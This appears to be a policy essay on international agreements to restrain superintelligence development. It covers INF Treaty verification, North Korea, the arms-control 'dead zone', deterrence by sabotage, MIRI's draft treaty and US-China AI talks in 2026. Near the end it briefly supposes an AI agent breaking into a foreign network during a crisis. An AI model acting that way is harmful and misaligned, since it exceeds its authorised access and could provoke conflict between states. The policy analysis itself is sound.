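The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that bitter rivals can verify a ban. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of land-based missiles, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. For 13 years, each could keep inspectors outside a factory where the other had made such missiles. The inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the factory, and x-ray some of them, without seeing what went on inside. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

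North Korea shows that enforcement can fail even when verification succeeds. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors began work in 1992, they found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the treaty. In 1994, American officials considered bombing its nuclear complex but feared that North Korea would respond by attacking South Korea. Instead, they negotiated a freeze, which broke down in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and United Nations sanctions have not made it disarm.

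The INF Treaty worked partly because each side gave up something the other feared, and because missiles are large enough for inspectors to count. The gain from cheating was also limited. When the United States decided that Russia had broken the treaty, it had time to withdraw and build missiles of its own. A country that discovered a secret superintelligence project might not have time to respond in the same way.

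North Korea's leaders thought nuclear weapons could keep them in power, so sanctions were not enough to stop them. A government could come to see superintelligence the same way. Thirteen years passed between North Korea's first refusal of an inspection and a nuclear test. An AI project might need only months, which would leave much less time for diplomacy and put more pressure on leaders to attack.

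### AI in the arms-control "dead zone"

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. They think arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to examine a system closely to tell what it is used for, and because the technology is so widespread, a close examination reveals many other secrets.

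A nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments can let inspectors in. An AI model that plans deliveries for a supermarket might also plan supplies for an army. To find out, inspectors might need its code, training data and details of how people use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

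MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem. It would ban every sufficiently large training run, civilian or military, so inspectors would need to know how much computation a run used but not what the model was for. Secrecy would still be a problem, because a developer that wanted to do a medium-sized run would have to show inspectors all its code and data. The draft would keep inspectors from taking data away and would allow more automated checks at sensitive military sites. A government might still refuse, or hide a project at one of those sites.

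Vaynman and Volpe propose that rivals try to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of limiting AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and AI companies could require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or record how they reach their decisions. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to get its military technology. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to markets and get help with compliance costs.

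They support the idea with the history of rockets. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed their space rockets and long-range missiles in similar ways. Later they put the missiles in underground silos to protect them, and kept the space rockets above ground so the rockets could carry heavier loads. Together these decisions made missiles much easier to count, though neither had anything to do with arms control.

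The comparison has limits, because leaving out a watermark is much easier than moving a missile silo. The cartel also would not pause AI development. Companies could keep building more capable civilian models, and a dangerous civilian model would be just as hard to control as a military one. The proposal could still reduce the risk of war by helping governments see what their rivals' armies were doing with AI.

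### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that rival states could restrain one another without a treaty. Each would hold back from trying to dominate the world with AI because it would expect the others to sabotage its project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. Sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering, and escalate to open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in roughly this position.

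For the threat to work, each state has to be able to see what its rivals are doing, recognise when they have gone too far, and set a project back by more than a few weeks. Its rivals have to believe that it would act, but would leave them alone if they held back. Both sides also have to keep any sabotage from growing into a war.

Critics doubt that these conditions hold, including the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller repeats that article's point that a state losing the race might happily trade its rook for its opponent's queen. Suppose the leader's AI industry is worth 100 and the laggard's is worth 40. If the laggard destroys the leader's industry and the leader retaliates in kind, both fall to zero and the laggard has closed a gap of 60,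 so the threat of such retaliation would not deter it. Nuclear deterrence is different because each side stands to lose far more than it could gain.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also reject the nuclear comparison. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but progress in AI is gradual and partly hidden, so a state might not know when to act. Sabotage may also only delay a project. If each attack delayed the project by three months and had a 2% chance of starting a war, holding a determined rival back for five years would take 20 attacks, with a 33% chance that at least one started a war.

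*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of MIRI, who later helped write the draft agreement, focuses on where to draw the line. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise the point at which AI begins to improve itself with little human help. Abecassis argues that this could be too late, because the final stages might go too fast for anyone to respond. An earlier line would leave more time but forbid much more of companies' everyday work.

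In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend using the threat of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance. They argue that deterrence has often worked without perfectly clear red lines, and that rivals can make the lines clearer by talking to each other. A state does not have to be certain that sabotage would succeed, as long as its rival expects a bid for dominance to provoke a response. They also think a large project would be hard to hide from foreign spies. They see the alternatives as a race that could end in disaster or an agreement with no means of enforcement.

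They are right that deterrence can work despite some uncertainty. But their preferred line now looks less clear than it did, because AI is already speeding up its own development at Anthropic and no government has publicly treated this as grounds for sabotage.

A company whose training run was secretly sabotaged might blame a software fault and learn nothing from the attack. A company might also blame a rival for a real software fault, which could start a conflict over an attack that never happened.

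An enforced pause and deterrence by sabotage have more in common than their supporters may like. Both depend in the end on a threat to wreck someone's AI project, and both could lead to war if a government misread the evidence. The table shows where they differ:

| | Deterrence by sabotage | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A bid for dominance, as each state judges it | A breach of written limits |
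| Main evidence | Spying | Declarations, inspections and spying |
| Steps before an attack | Whatever warnings a state chooses to give | Complaint, explanation, inspection and sanctions, except in an emergency |
| Limits on the attacker's own AI | None required | The same as for everyone else |

The last row may matter most. If a state sabotages a rival while continuing its own project, it looks as if it wants to win. It has a better chance of convincing others that it fears the technology if it has already stopped. An agreement would also let innocent countries clear themselves before anyone attacked. But deterrence by sabotage doesn't require an agreement, so it could restrain states for which a treaty is politically impossible.

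### Does a pact need trust?

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks rivals can reach an agreement on AI without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she proposes that they agree to slow or stop certain kinds of development when agreed warning signs appear, such as a sharp rise in how much AI research AI does by itself. She writes that perfect verification is impossible, but that cheating need only be easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

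The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what a cheat hopes to gain. Suppose a government values a successful secret project at 10 and loses 10 if others catch it. Cheating is a bad bet if the chance of getting caught is above 50%. If the government values success at 90 because it expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world, the chance has to be above 90%. Raising the penalty to 90 would lower the threshold to 50% again, but a penalty that severe might have to be a war.

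Vaynman and Volpe similarly conclude that their cartel could work only if nobody could keep a secret lead for long and cheating offered a limited advantage. A pact without trust is therefore easiest to keep if superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage or if governments fear that a secret project would escape their control, and hardest if they expect to control superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage from it.

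Verification also requires some trust. MIRI's draft would have each country hand over the locations of its AI chips and gather them into fewer places. According to the draft, this would make the chips easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. The list of locations would also help an enemy plan a surprise attack on a country that had kept the agreement. Inspectors could also be spies. American officials admitted in 1999 that American intelligence agents had worked undercover on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

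A country also has to believe that if it complies, its rival will hold back in return. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to keep tightening its restrictions whatever they did, they would gain little from inspections that proved their honesty. They would also have to trust that the agreement would last. The draft requires any country that wants to leave to give a year's notice and give up its AI chips first, but a superpower might refuse. The proposal mentions a technical remedy that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chips. This would make leaving less attractive, but each would have to trust the other not to use this power in an unrelated dispute.

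Rivals would need some confidence that the other side would not misuse inspections and would leave them alone if they complied, but they would not need to like each other or believe each other's promises about AI. The INF Treaty suggests that enemies can build this confidence gradually, but it covered weapons that neither superpower needed to survive.

### Where US-China talks stand

American and Chinese diplomats have discussed reducing the risks of AI, but they have not agreed to slow its development. When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal did not cover American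 controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

Trump and Xi accepted the main idea when they met in Washington later that week. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They did not sign a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

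*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a press release, but a treaty limiting "superintelligence" would need to define the term exactly.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the talks would also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plans included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'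 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control and coordinate against its security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

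That agreement is broader than the one Xi made with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean just approving a computer's plan, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

The talks have not settled the dispute over chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new US restrictions on AI chips as a test of improved US-China relations. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft as another source of mistrust.

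The alert channel could still be useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network during a crisis. China would be more likely to believe an American explanation if the two sides had already used the channel for smaller incidents. MIRI's draft lists AI hotlines between the two governments as a step they could take immediately. It also recommends that countries share the locations of large data centres and develop chips that can report how people are using them, but the announcements from Washington and Shenzhen included neither measure.
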